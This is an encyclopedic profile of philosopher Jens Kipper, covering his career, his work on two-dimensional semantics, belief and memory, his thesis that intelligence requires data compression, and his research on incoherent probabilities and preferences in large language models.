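# Jens Kipper, philosopher of mind, language and artificial intelligence

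## Who is Jens Kipper, and how did he come to write about artificial intelligence?

Jens Kipper is a philosopher who studied in Germany and now works in the United States. He is Associate Professor of Philosophy at the University of Rochester and affiliated faculty at its Goergen Institute for Data Science and Artificial Intelligence. Most of his work is in the philosophy of language and mind, and he counts the philosophy of artificial intelligence (AI) as part of that. His department page, *Jens Kipper*, lists epistemology alongside language and mind but has no separate entry for AI. He had been publishing on meaning, knowledge and the mind for years before he published on AI.

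Philosophy of mind is the study of what thoughts, feelings and experiences are and how they relate to brains and bodies. Philosophy of language is the study of what it is for words and sentences to mean something and how people communicate with them. Epistemology is the study of what knowledge is and what makes a belief reasonable. Kipper also discusses two kinds of AI system. An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. Training on examples adjusts the strength of the connections until the outputs are useful. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on LLMs.

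### Medical ethics, then meaning

Kipper took a master's degree in philosophy at the University of Bonn in 2005, according to the University of Rochester's *New Faculty 2018-2019*. His early publications include several in medical ethics, all co-written. In 2007 he, Thomas Heinemann, Christian Hoppe and other colleagues published an article in the medical journal *Deutsches Ärzteblatt* on incidental findings in brain imaging, which are unexpected abnormalities in the scans of healthy volunteers taking part in experiments. According to the article, a researcher is not the volunteer's doctor, and records and analyses the scans for scientific purposes rather than for diagnosis. Volunteers must know this beforehand and agree in advance to be told of any findings. The researcher did not cause the abnormality but still has a duty not to do further harm in the way he or she breaks the news. These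 rules are based on two principles of medical ethics, respect for a person's autonomy and the duty to avoid harm.

Kipper published two more co-written works in 2010. One was an article, again with Heinemann, on what molecular medicine is and where it sits between basic science and the treatment of patients. They thought ethicists needed to settle this question before judging the field's aims. The other was a textbook, *Forschungsethik: eine Einführung* (*Research Ethics: An Introduction*), which covers the rules of scientific practice, the conditions under which research on humans is legitimate, and the ethics of animal experiments. Jun Matsuda translated it into Japanese in 2013. Kipper's co-authors on the textbook were Michael Fuchs, Thomas Heinemann and others. Rochester's announcements of his appointment name his co-author as "Thomas Fuchs"; the university seems to have combined two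 names. These works establish that Kipper had practice in applied ethics, but because they were co-written, they are weak evidence for which positions were his own.

In the same year he published an article of his own on the methods of philosophy. Philosophers often test a theory by imagining a case and asking what one would say about it, such as whether a person in that situation would know something. Experimental philosophers study these reactions empirically, asking whether other philosophers and laypeople share them and what influences them, and some conclude that the traditional "armchair" method is under threat. In "Philosophers and Grammarians" Kipper argued that armchair philosophers and grammarians have such similar aims and methods that if the experimental critique threatens armchair philosophy, it threatens grammar too. Critics who want to spare grammar need a narrower critique,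 which Kipper argued is hard to formulate, though he left some room for one.

The article brought him into a debate that occupied him for several years. Joachim Horvath and Thomas Grundmann reprinted it in their 2012 collection *Experimental Philosophy and its Critics*, and in 2014 Kipper edited *Die experimentelle Philosophie in der Diskussion* (*Experimental Philosophy in Discussion*) with them for Suhrkamp. That volume included leading supporters and opponents of the movement, and was partly meant to bring a debate that had mostly taken place in English into German philosophy. Kipper returned to the subject in 2019 with a chapter for a German handbook of epistemology.

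Kipper received his doctorate from the University of Cologne in 2012. His first book as sole author, a study of conceptual analysis and a theory of meaning called two-dimensional semantics, appeared the same year. He taught at Cologne and then at the University of Bielefeld, where he was an assistant professor. At Bielefeld he taught undergraduate courses on the philosophy of language, perception and scientific explanation, and graduate seminars on consciousness, mental content (what a thought is about and how the thought presents it), and philosophy and science fiction. Rochester's announcements don't include the dates of the Bielefeld post or the name of his doctoral supervisor.

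Kipper worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for eighteen months in 2015 and 2016 on a fellowship from the German Research Foundation (DFG). His project, described in the DFG summary *Internalist Theories of Intentionality and Modal Cognition*, concerned intentionality, the way beliefs and desires are about things. Internalists hold that what goes on inside a person's head completely determines the content of these states, while externalists think it also depends on the person's surroundings. Internalism had lost ground over the previous decades, and so had the idea that people can find out what is possible or necessary by thought alone. He wanted to know whether the two declines were connected, and whether a workable internalism could allow for such knowledge.

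A second DFG grant, in 2018, funded further work on the same theme. In this project, titled *Contextual-Epistemic 2D Semantics, the Cogito-A Priori, and the Problem of Intentionality*, Kipper proposed to explain how mental states get their contents in terms of what a subject could know without any sensory input. Shortly before he moved to America, then, his funded research was still about how minds represent the world, and neither project's summary mentions AI.

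### The move to Rochester

Kipper joined the University of Rochester as an assistant professor in the 2018–19 academic year. The philosophy department's spring 2019 newsletter included a short note in which he looked back on his first year there. On April 30, 2019, the university's news service introduced him to a wider public in an article by Kathleen McGarvey that consists mostly of his own answers. Rochester later promoted him to associate professor, but his department page lists the new rank without a date.

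McGarvey's 2019 article for the University of Rochester, *‘Filtering the patterns that matter to us’*, is the best evidence for how Kipper himself connects his earlier work with AI. Kipper had a background relevant to both ends of the philosophy of AI, which Randall Curren, then chair of the department, is quoted in the article as describing as a spectrum from the nature of intelligence to the social and ethical effects of the technology.

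Ethics is the clearer of the two. "I have a background in applied ethics," Kipper told McGarvey, and in the same sentence he mentioned the course he had introduced on the philosophy of AI, where he discussed the future of jobs, privacy and bias with his students. He was describing what equipped him to teach the subject, and did not say that medical ethics had led him to it. About nine years separate the research ethics textbook from his first papers on AI, and most of what he published in between was on language and knowledge.

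Kipper also came to artificial intelligence through his theory of meaning. He distinguished objective information, such as the geographical coordinates of Rochester, from what he called self-locating information, such as the fact that two people are standing two metres apart. Unlike the coordinates, self-locating information depends on where one is and goes out of date when one moves. Much of what people take in is self-locating, and Kipper presented two-dimensional semantics as a tool for describing how the two kinds of information fit together. He then applied the distinction to a self-driving car. The car has to combine GPS data, which he classed as objective, with information about its position relative to the cars around it.

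The example simplifies a little. A GPS reading gives the car's own position, so it is already self-locating, and the objective part is the map. This hardly weakens the point, since a car with a perfect map could not drive anywhere without locating itself on it. But the example does not show that engineers need the philosophical theory. Kipper called the topic important for AI, but he did not suggest that anyone was using two-dimensional semantics to build cars.

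Kipper also said AI interests him because it "gives us a different perspective on ourselves". Someone who asks how to build a thing that solves a certain problem, he said, is also looking at human beings as an engineer would. This fits his first published paper on AI, which argues for a link between intelligence and data compression, or storing information in less space. He reported its publication in the spring 2019 newsletter, after what he described as a very long struggle with the most extensive referee reports he had ever received.

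Kipper's interest in AI seems to be older than his American job, even though nearly all of his publications on AI came after he started it. A paper that came out in his first year at Rochester after long refereeing was very probably under way while he was still in Germany, and he told McGarvey that he had taught a course on AI there. He doesn't name a single turning point, such as a book or an event, in either the interview or his newsletter notes. The data compression paper is about what intelligence is, which counts against seeing his AI work as an ethicist's return to practical questions, though the order of his publications might suggest that.

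### Teaching and learning among computer scientists

Kipper's AI course in Germany had been for philosophy students only. His Rochester classes included students of computer science, engineering and economics as well, and he liked the mixture because AI touches so many subjects. He also found the scientists there open to working with philosophers, which he said is not the case at every university. "I'm not a computer scientist," he said, and he thought it important to exchange information with people who had the expertise he lacked. He was also planning a course on philosophy and science fiction, a subject he had already taught at Bielefeld. Very theoretical material can be hard for students to get into, and he sees a story whose characters face a philosophical problem as a more vivid version of a thought experiment.

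The next year, Kipper published a book in German on the social impact of AI and, with Thomas Myers and others, an introduction to AI for orthopaedic surgeons in *The Journal of Bone & Joint Surgery*. He wrote in the department's spring newsletter (University of Rochester, 2020) that the article "came as much as a surprise to me as to anyone else". Kipper was again working with medical researchers, as he had when he started out in 2007, but now he contributed his knowledge of AI and left the orthopaedics to his co-authors.

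In the autumn of 2021 he became a student again, on a Bridging Fellowship in Rochester's computer science department that allowed him to take classes there. In the University of Rochester's *Department of Philosophy Newsletter* (2022), he described this as being "promoted to being a student". He was on leave the following spring, so he did not teach at all that academic year. He used the time to work on a textbook on the philosophy of AI and another book on intentionality. He had also begun a project that used language models as a tool for studying the complexity of concepts.

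*Why Vagueness Persists but Doesn't Proliferate in Natural Language*, a talk from Kipper's years as an assistant professor, shows a similar approach. It addresses the old puzzle of why languages keep vague words such as "tall", which seem less efficient than precise ones. Kipper and his collaborators used signalling games, mathematical models in which agents learn to coordinate on signals. Each generation learned from a limited sample of the previous generation's signals. With several common learning algorithms, vagueness appeared and then stayed stable over many generations. The University of Rochester's notice of the talk gives no year, so it is unclear whether the work came before or after his time in the computer science department.

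Kipper and Jon Herington, a Rochester philosopher who works on the ethics of data and algorithms, led the creation of a group of courses on the ethics of technology. According to the University of Rochester's *Dept. of Philosophy Newsletter* (2023), the courses aim to correct the idea that ethics merely holds back scientific progress, and their subjects include AI, biased algorithms and sustainability. Kipper also continued to teach and supervise in his older fields. He and his colleague Zeynep Soysal, with whom he often writes, advised John Kwak's dissertation on what it takes to be competent with a word. They later taught a seminar on a priori knowledge, which does not rest on observation or experiment.

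The textbook has taken longer than he hoped. In the University of Rochester's *Department of Philosophy Newsletter* (2024), he said he was "still trying to write" it that spring and complained of having more projects than working brain cells. In the department's 2025 newsletter, the doctoral student Yun-Cheng Dylan Wang reported that a conference in Taipei had accepted a paper he wrote for Kipper's course on the philosophy of AI. The paper is about the interpretability of LLMs, the problem of working out what goes on inside them.

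## What are his main ideas about meaning, knowledge and memory?

Most of Kipper's work on language and mind uses two-dimensional semantics, a theory on which an expression has two kinds of meaning. One kind is tied to what people can know by reflection, and the other to what the expression picks out in situations that could have arisen but did not. Kipper prefers the version developed by David Chalmers and Frank Jackson. He has defended it, applied it to conceptual analysis and communication, and in one paper criticised an argument Chalmers gave for it.

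### Water and H2O

A possible world is a complete way things could have been. Many philosophers describe the meaning of an expression by its intension, a rule that gives what the expression applies to in each possible world. Kipper's 2018 entry in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Two-Dimensional Semantics*, illustrates this with "Anand" and "the 15th world chess champion", which both apply to Viswanathan Anand. But Boris Gelfand could have won the 2007 championship tournament. In a world where he did, the description applies to Gelfand while the name still applies to Anand, so the two expressions have different intensions.

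Two-dimensionalists think a word such as "water" needs two intensions. Their standard example is Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, an imagined place where the liquid in rivers and lakes looks and behaves just like water but has a different chemical structure, XYZ. In *Two-dimensionalism and the necessary a posteriori*, a chapter of his 2012 book, Kipper explains that there are two ways to ask whether that liquid is water.

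One can treat Twin Earth as a way things could have been, given that the lakes of the actual world hold H2O. XYZ is then only a liquid that resembles water, and the secondary intension of "water" picks out H2O in every world. One can also suppose that Twin Earth is the actual world and that chemists will find XYZ in the lakes. Water would then turn out to be XYZ, so the primary intension of "water" picks out XYZ in that world.

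The table below, adapted from Kipper's chapter, shows when "water is H2O" is true. For each row, we suppose that a different world is the actual one, then judge whether the sentence is true of the world in each column. ABC is another invented liquid.

| If the actual lakes hold... | H2O world | XYZ world | ABC world |
|---|---|---|---|
| H2O | true | true | true |
| XYZ | false | false | false |
| ABC | false | false | false |

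The actual lakes hold H2O, so the top row gives the secondary intension. Every entry in that row is true, which makes "water is H2O" necessary. The primary intension runs down the diagonal from the top left: true, false, false. Someone who has never analysed a sample of water doesn't know which row describes the actual world and can't find out by reflection alone, so "water is H2O" is not knowable a priori.

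"Reflection" here means ideal reflection. A schoolboy who has not worked out 2 to the power of 7 may think the answer could be 64 or 256, but enough reasoning rules out both. The primary intension includes only possibilities that an ideal reasoner could not rule out.

### What reflection can teach

In *A Two-Dimensionalist Guide to Conceptual Analysis* (2012), Kipper asks how much philosophers can learn by reflecting on their concepts. One difficulty is that reflection gives access to primary intensions, but philosophers usually want to know what is really possible or necessary. Kipper's example is Hilary Kornblith, a critic of conceptual analysis, who holds that knowledge is, necessarily, true belief produced by a reliable process. Kornblith can accept that nobody knows this a priori, because he is studying knowledge itself and not people's concept of it.

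Kipper's answer depends on a principle he takes from Chalmers, called metaphysical plenitude. It states that whenever ideal reflection cannot rule something out, there is a possible world that would make it true if that world were actual. This is compatible with the fact that water could not have been XYZ. A world with XYZ in its lakes is still possible, and the only mistake is to describe it as one where water is XYZ. If the principle is true, reflection reveals real possibilities, though people may misdescribe them.

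His argument also requires what Chalmers calls scrutability. Roughly, anyone who has a concept and enough information about a situation can work out what the concept applies to there. The information must be in neutral terms, which excludes words like "water" whose two intensions differ. In principle, a philosopher could then collect the verdicts for every situation into an exact analysis. Such a list would be useless if it had no pattern, but Kipper thought that unlikely. He also pointed out that philosophers have used counterexamples to improve definitions of knowledge.

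D. Gene Witmer (2013), a philosopher at the University of Florida, reviewed the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. He found it systematic and careful, but pointed out a limit to what it establishes. Philosophers usually treat an imagined case as a way things could have been, but reflection is guaranteed to work only when they treat the case as actual. This difference doesn't matter for a concept whose two intensions coincide. Kipper rebutted arguments that such concepts are rare, but according to Witmer he did not show that philosophers mostly deal with them.

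One of Witmer's more direct objections concerns shared concepts. Kipper accepted that speakers often associate different primary intensions with the same word, so he assigned these intensions to individual thoughts. He allowed that two people have the same concept if their secondary intensions match and their primary intensions are similar enough. But then two people could have the same concept and the same information and still reach different verdicts about a case, which fits badly with scrutability.

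Witmer thought a problem about the a priori was more serious. Kipper required only that a priori knowledge be justified independently of the senses, and as strongly as people demand for empirical knowledge. Justification of that strength can leave room for error. A philosopher might reasonably conclude from a true description that someone has knowledge when the person does not. The description would then fail to give a sufficient condition for knowledge, which an analysis is supposed to supply. Kipper chose the weaker standard because he thought a stricter one would make a priori knowledge needlessly hard to get. That is a fair reason if conceptual analysis is a fallible method like any other, but the weaker standard still can't guarantee sufficient conditions, which an exact analysis needs.

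Witmer's last objection was that two situations might be alike in every description the neutral vocabulary allows and still differ in a way that matters to some concept. Kipper argued that people who deny scrutability end up as sceptics about ordinary features of the world. Witmer replied that they could avoid this scepticism by describing the difference in less neutral words.

He also noted that the book did not discuss W. V. Quine, who doubted that any principled line separates what belongs to a concept from what people merely believe about the thing. Nine years later, Kipper dealt more directly with this issue in a paper with Zeynep Soysal about sentences of the form "if the world is like this, then water is H2O", where "this" stands for a full neutral description. Chalmers had argued that nobody can rationally give up such a sentence without changing what the words mean. His argument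 used Bayesianism, the view that rational people hold beliefs in degrees and adjust them to evidence by the laws of probability.

Kipper and Soysal (2021) replied in *Are scrutability conditionals rationally deniable?* that even if nobody can rationally abandon the sentence, a person might still rationally deny it while meaning the same by it as everyone else. If every sentence were deniable in this way, they wrote, this would be "devastating" for large parts of Chalmers's philosophical program. They thought his best option was to appeal to theorems according to which rational people who start with different opinions come to agree as evidence accumulates. But to show that the theorems apply, he would in effect have to assume scrutability, the thesis he wanted to support.

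Kipper and Soysal concluded that Bayesianism neither conflicts with Chalmers's framework nor supports it. Kipper's 2012 book relies on the same framework, so the conclusion removed a possible support for his own position. It does not affect his earlier argument from scepticism, which does not depend on Bayesianism.

### Sharing a thought about oneself

Suppose Anna thinks "I am lost" and says so, and Ben believes her. It is hard to say what they then share, because Anna's thought is self-locating, like a driver's knowledge of where the nearest car is. Still, it is natural to say that Ben now has the thought she had.

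According to an influential theory by David Lewis, the content of a self-locating thought is a set of centered worlds. A centered world is a possible world with one individual marked at one time, like a map with a "you are here" arrow. When Anna thinks "I am lost," her thought is true in every centered world where the marked individual is lost. If Ben adopted that content, he would believe that he himself was lost.

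Kipper was already working on this problem at Cologne. In the summary of a German talk, *Kommunikation und Konsens (nur in 2D)* (*Communication and Consensus (Only in 2D)*), he pointed out that on Lewis's theory Cristiano Ronaldo and Zlatan Ibrahimović have the same belief if each thinks he is the best footballer in the world, while Angela Merkel's belief that she herself was chancellor differed from Sigmar Gabriel's belief that Merkel was chancellor. Lewis's theory captures how things look to each person, but it gets communication backwards, because the footballers disagree while Merkel and Gabriel agree.

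Kipper's solution, set out in a 2018 article, is to use both intensions. The primary intension of Anna's thought is true wherever the marked individual is lost. The primary intension of Ben's thought is true wherever the person the marked individual is listening to is lost. These differ, as they should, because Anna may start looking for a map while Ben starts giving directions. But the secondary intensions are the same, since both thoughts are true in exactly those worlds where Anna is lost. On Kipper's account, the speaker passes this shared secondary intension to the hearer.

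He then turned to Robert Stalnaker's leading rival account. Stalnaker holds that a conversation takes place against a common ground, which is what speaker and hearer both take for granted and take each other to take for granted. When a hearer accepts an assertion, its content joins the common ground and rules out some possibilities. In *When Lingens meets Frege* (2020), Kipper argued that people can communicate successfully without any of this.

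His argument uses a story in which Frege is an assassin whose target is a man called Lingens, whom he has never seen. On his way to find Lingens, Frege witnesses an explosion, and a dazed man tells him, "I can't remember who I am". The man is Lingens. The blast has deafened him, so he can't hear his own words and thinks he has lost his voice, but Frege still learns something from him.

Stalnaker has two candidates for the proposition that was added to the common ground. One is the proposition about Lingens that he cannot remember who he is. But Frege has heard of Lingens and still believes that Lingens remembers who he is. The other is what Stalnaker calls the diagonal proposition, which here means that the words just spoken are true, whoever spoke them. Frege believes that, but Lingens does not, because he doesn't think he has spoken.

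In a sequel, the two men have become friends and Frege has realised who Lingens is. An accomplice is on his way to kill Lingens, so Frege tries to type "You are Lingens" on a phone hidden in his pocket. He thinks he has probably failed, but the message arrives in time and Lingens escapes. Again the sender does not believe that a message exists, let alone that it is true.

Kipper considered the reply that these are freak cases and that Stalnaker's theory is about proper conversations, in which everyone knows what has been said. He objected that if Lingens had heard himself speak, he would have told Frege the same thing, so the content should not depend on whether he heard himself. He also thought that people who communicate through devices are commonly unsure whether a message has gone out. Mailing lists raise a related problem for Stalnaker's more recent work, which represents each participant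 in a conversation by a separate marked individual. Someone who writes to a mailing list may not know how many people are on it.

Kipper kept the idea of common ground for cases where it works, such as when two people in the same building agree that "this building is safe". Their thoughts have the same primary and secondary intensions, and the primary intension becomes part of their common ground.

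On Kipper's own account, speaker and hearer always have a thought in common, but sometimes that thought is not what made the message worth sending. The pocket message is an example. The secondary intension of "You are Lingens" is simply that Lingens is Lingens, which is true in every possible world and so, as Kipper acknowledged, rules nothing out. The information that saved Lingens's life is in the primary intension of his new belief, which Frege does not share.

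Kipper's research on vagueness concerns how speakers come to coordinate on words in the first place. It starts from the economist Barton Lipman's argument that vague languages cannot be optimal. Previous researchers had modelled vagueness as randomness, as if speakers tossed a coin over borderline cases. Kipper and his collaborators instead modelled it as a gap. According to the University of Rochester's notice of his talk, speakers hardly use either signal in a range of cases that lies between two ranges where they do use one. For example, people call some men tall and others short, but mostly use neither word for those in between. A vague language can be optimal under this definition, which removes part of the puzzle before the simulations of language learning begin.

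### Belief without perfect logic

Any theory that describes beliefs by possible worlds has trouble with the schoolboy who has not worked out 2 to the power of 7. Every mathematical truth holds in all possible worlds, so on the simplest version of such a theory they all have the same content, and anyone who believes one believes them all. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience. Primary intensions do not solve it, because every a priori truth has a primary intension that is true everywhere.

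One response is that people believe answers to questions. A question divides the possible worlds into groups, one for each answer, and a person may have settled one question without settling another whose answer logically follows. In *The Role of Questions, Circumstances, and Algorithms in Belief* (2022), Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal argued that the problem remains. Question-based theories still imply that people draw some inferences they actually fail to draw, and many failures of logic have nothing to do with which question someone is asking.

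Their own proposal adds the procedure a person uses to reach a decision. On this view, to believe something is to be disposed to use a procedure that, in normal circumstances, leads one to act on that information. Someone can therefore have a belief and still fail to act on it when conditions are unusual. *Idle Questions*, a later article by the same three philosophers in *The Journal of Philosophy*, criticised Daniel Hoek's version of the question-based theory for tying belief too rigidly to action.

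### Why people remember the past and not the future

With David Wolpert, a physicist at the Santa Fe Institute, Kipper has studied a different limit on knowledge. People know much more about last month's weather than about next month's, but it is not obvious why, because the basic laws of physics work the same way in both directions of time. A common explanation relies on the second law of thermodynamics, which states that the entropy (roughly, the disorder) of an isolated system tends to increase.

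The philosophers David Albert and Barry Loewer trace the difference between our knowledge of the past and of the future to the very low entropy of the early universe. Wolpert and Kipper (2024), in *Memory Systems, the Epistemic Arrow of Time, and the Second Law*, objected that this explanation works only for things whose own entropy is rising, such as a melting block of ice. The weather is different, because the Earth takes in energy from the sun and gives off waste heat, and its own entropy stays roughly level. Wolpert and Kipper therefore looked for the role of the second law of thermodynamics in how memories form, not in the things people remember.

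They defined a memory system very broadly, as anything whose present state gives information about the outside world at another time, and distinguished three types:

- **Type 1** gives this information through its own present state alone.
- **Type 2** gives it only in combination with some knowledge of the present state of the world around it. Computer memory is the main example. Someone who knows which program is running and what is in one part of the memory can work out what was in another part earlier, or what will be there later. This type works in both directions of time.
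- **Type 3** is a special case of Type 1, in which the present state also shows that the system was once in a known starting state. Footprints on a beach are an example.

The footprints illustrate the role of the second law. A passer-by can infer from a line of prints that someone walked there, but only because the sand was smooth beforehand. Nobody needs to have seen it smooth, since the tide reliably flattens the beach. This flattening simplifies the pattern on the sand while increasing the total entropy of sand and sea. The second law allows that process to run in only one direction, so the smooth beach lies in the past, and the prints carry information only about the past. Photographic film and flash drives work in the same way, with a chemical or electronic process in place of the tide.

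Wolpert and Kipper argued that human memory is probably also of Type 3, because it is only of the past and can be very detailed, like a photograph. They admitted that how the brain physically stores information is largely unknown. The first reason is weak support, because the one-way character of human memory is what they set out to explain. The second is an analogy, and neither is evidence about the brain itself. They also did not prove that no other types of memory exist or that a Type 3 memory of the future is impossible.

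Wolpert and Kipper also found a problem in the usual attempt to derive the second law from the low entropy of the early universe. That argument uses the entropy near the Big Bang and the entropy now. If entropy changes at random by rules that are the same in both directions of time, fixing both values can imply that entropy was slightly higher a moment ago than it is now, and that it falls towards its low starting point only further back. They showed this with a random walk on a two-dimensional grid. They expected the effect to be tiny or absent in a universe as large as ours, but had not done the calculation to confirm this.

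## What does he think a machine needs in order to be intelligent and rational?

Kipper thinks that nothing can be intelligent without compressing data, that is, using patterns in the data to save space. He argued for this in a paper on board games, published online in 2019 and in print in 2021. His more recent work on LLMs is about rationality, in particular whether a model's probabilities and choices are consistent enough that nobody can exploit it.

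### A paradox about intuition

Kipper (2021), in *Intuition, intelligence, data compression*, used chess and Go as examples of problem solving, and the programs that play them as models of human thinking. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Game-playing programs combine a search function, which looks ahead through possible moves and replies, with a value function, which scores a position without looking ahead.
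2. The value function does the work that intuition does in humans, and in essentially the same way. A strong player can often see that a position is bad before working through any moves.
3. Using an ordinary value function is a simpler and less accurate form of using a lookup table, which is a stored list of verdicts on positions.
4. People don't usually regard using a lookup table as intelligent.
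5. People do usually regard relying on intuition as intelligent.

If looking up perfect answers takes no intelligence, it is hard to see how a rougher version of the same process could take much.

Philosophers have long had a low opinion of lookup tables. Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible turn of a conversation. It could pass the Turing test, in which a machine must converse so well that people can't tell it from a human. But Block wrote that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" (quoted in Grant 2022).

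Kipper resolved the paradox by adding the condition that intelligence requires data compression. A table with a separate entry for every position compresses nothing, so using it can be unintelligent even if every entry is correct. Intuition cannot store every position, so it has to rely on patterns that many positions share. On this account, a value function's simplicity allows it to be intelligent, even though that simplicity made it look like a poor substitute for the table.

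A game shows the difference. Two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A player who faces four counters will lose, because the opponent can take whatever is left. The same is true of every multiple of four, and a player who faces any other pile can win. One program could store a table of pile sizes up to 1,000, each marked "won" or "lost", while another stores only the rule that multiples of four are lost. They play equally well up to 1,000 counters, but only the second program uses a pattern, so it can also handle a pile of 1,004.

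Chess has far too many positions for a complete table. Kipper used this kind of limit to support his view. He argued that all cognitive systems have limited resources, and that any such system has to compress data to solve complex problems. This is a good reason to expect compression in every intelligent thing we meet, but it doesn't show that a machine with unlimited memory would be unintelligent if it used a table. To show that, Kipper needs the common judgement that lookup tables aren't intelligent. Someone could reject that judgement by holding that a machine that reliably solves hard problems is intelligent however it solves them.

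### Chess and faces

In his 2019 interview with the University of Rochester, Kipper applied the idea to perception. "Human cognition is all about compressing data," he said, because the senses take in far more every second than anyone can attend to. He pointed out that computers still struggled to recognise faces in 1997, the year a computer first won a match against the reigning world chess champion. Small children recognise faces but don't play chess, even though chess seems the more sophisticated task. Kipper attributed the computers' difficulty to the many features a face has, and said the crucial part is to focus on the right ones.

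The example fits his theory well. A chess position is already a compact description, recording little more than which piece stands on which square. A photograph of a face contains many thousands of points of colour that change with the light and the angle, and a program has to find the patterns that stay the same. Neural networks have since become very good at learning such patterns from examples.

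But Kipper's condition, as he states it in the paper's abstract, doesn't settle whether a machine has to do the compressing itself or can get credit for patterns that someone else found. The engineers who built IBM's Deep Blue, the 1997 chess program, designed much of its value function themselves, so they had found many of the patterns before it played a game.

### Is compression enough?

Kipper claimed only that compression is necessary for intelligence, so programs that make ZIP files are not a counterexample, even though they compress data and hardly anyone would call them intelligent. *The Information-theoretic and Algorithmic Approach to Human, Animal and Artificial Cognition* (2015) had already proposed that compression is a necessary but "clearly not a sufficient" condition for minds and consciousness.

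Short rules can also be bad ones. In the counters game, the rule "every pile is won" is as short as a rule could be and is correct for 750 of the 1,000 piles, as is the rule "even piles are lost". But the first rule gives no basis for choosing between moves, so a program that uses it finds a winning move only about a third of the time. A program that tries to leave its opponent an even pile finds one about two-thirds of the time. Kipper can exclude the first rule because he presents compression as one condition among others and can also require success at the task. To say which of two systems is more intelligent, though, he would need to explain how much accuracy a system may give up for compactness.

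A harder case is a program that keeps the table of 1,000 piles in a ZIP file and unpacks it before each move. The file is tiny because the entries repeat every four piles. The program has compressed its data, but it still plays by looking up the answer.

*Why We Care About Understanding* (2026), which defends the view that comprehension makes compression possible, replies to cases like this. Even ordinary file compression is sensitive to some structure in the data, but very different structures can be used to compress the same data. So how much a system compresses does not determine what it understands. The ZIP file happens to capture the pattern that decides the game with the counters, but with a list of chess positions it would probably capture regularities in how someone had written them down.

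Kipper could accept this. In the interview he said that humans are good at "filtering the patterns that matter to us", which requires more than saving space. But then the choice of patterns matters at least as much as the compression.

### Dutch books and money pumps

A system can be very good at finding patterns and still contradict itself. In "Dutch Books and Money Pumps", Kipper, Alina Chadwick and Anson Kahng examined two ways LLMs do this. They wrote the paper for the *4th International Conference on Human and Artificial Rationalities*, held in Paris in September 2025. Kahng is a computer scientist at the University of Rochester. According to the university's page *Anson Kahng*, he works on computational social choice, which uses computer science to study voting and other group decisions.

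A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable by a person's own stated probabilities, that together guarantee a loss. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.5 that it will not. A fair price for a bet that pays one dollar is then 60 cents if the bet is on rain and 50 cents if it is on no rain. Buying both bets costs $1.10 and returns $1.00 whether or not it rains.

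Real models make mistakes of this kind. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, asked in separate chats, gave a 50% chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election and a 55% chance that a non-Democrat would win. The model also gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of the Donbas at the end of October 2026, but an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%.

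A money pump exploits preferences instead of probabilities. Suppose a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a dollar to swap any option for one it prefers. If it starts with A, it pays to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, and ends up where it started but three dollars poorer. Gustafsson (2022) describes a version in which only the last swap costs money, which still guarantees a loss.

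One objection is that a sensible agent would foresee the loss and refuse the first trade. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson accepts that foresight blocks the standard version but argues that other versions work even on agents who use foresight. LLMs are more vulnerable anyway if each offer comes in a separate conversation, because they can't see the whole series.

Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper gave a practical reason for fixing the problem. People increasingly use LLMs as agents for real tasks, such as automated negotiation, and a model that others can exploit is a safety concern. In the abstract, they report the common claim that a rational agent must have coherent probabilities and transitive preferences (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C). They don't say there that intelligence requires them, which would be hard to defend because people's probability judgements are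 often incoherent too.

They also wrote that earlier research had found that LLMs commonly fail on both counts. The evidence on preferences is more mixed. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models and found that they generally had transitive preferences. Violations occurred only in versions tuned for chat or for following instructions.

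### Could a language model ever be coherent?

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argued that the fault lies in how these systems work. An LLM assigns probabilities to possible next words, then produces either the most likely word or one chosen at random, weighted by those probabilities. So when someone asks how likely an event is, the LLM predicts which answer would probably follow the question. Goldstein thinks this differs in structure from estimating how likely the event is.

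He illustrated this with two events, A and B, that can't both happen. The model divides its confidence among three estimates, each of which is coherent on its own.

| | Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Estimate 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Estimate 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Most likely answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

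Estimate 1 gives the most likely answer for A alone and for B alone. But Estimates 2 and 3 agree about "A or B", so the most likely answer there is theirs, 30%, with a combined weight of 0.6. The model's answers are therefore 30%, 40% and 30%, although the last should be the sum of the other two. With bets that pay $100, the model would buy a bet on A for $30 and a bet on B for $40, and sell a bet on "A or B" for $30, losing $40 whatever happens. A person with the same uncertainty would take the weighted average, which is coherent.

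Preferences can go wrong in the same way. Goldstein imagined a model that gives a weight of 0.4 to the ranking ABC and 0.2 each to BCA, CAB and CBA. Asked about two options at a time, it chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each with a weight of 0.6. This is Condorcet's voting paradox, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A even though no voter has circular preferences.

The word "never" in Goldstein's title depends on his assumptions that the model's probabilities for words are consistent with what the sentences mean, and that the model spreads its confidence widely enough for its most likely estimate to have a weight below one half. A model that put all its confidence on 21%, 25% and 46% would be coherent. Goldstein argues that training discourages such certainty, because models predict text better when they spread their confidence. He also allows that a model might avoid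 the problem within a single conversation, where it can take its earlier answers into account.

### The rationality layer

Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper treated the problem as one of aggregation, like turning many people's opinions into one group decision. They proposed a separate "rationality layer" that samples the LLM's answers and derives coherent probabilities from them. Goldstein's example shows why this might work. Someone who asked his imaginary model each question many times and averaged the replies would get close to 21%, 25% and 46%.

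For preferences, the layer uses a voting rule. It starts from a graph with a point for each option and an arrow for each pair, running from the option that wins a majority of the sampled choices to the one that loses. The layer then finds a maximum cut, which is the division of the options into two groups that the greatest number or weight of arrows cross. It repeats this step to build a ranking in stages.

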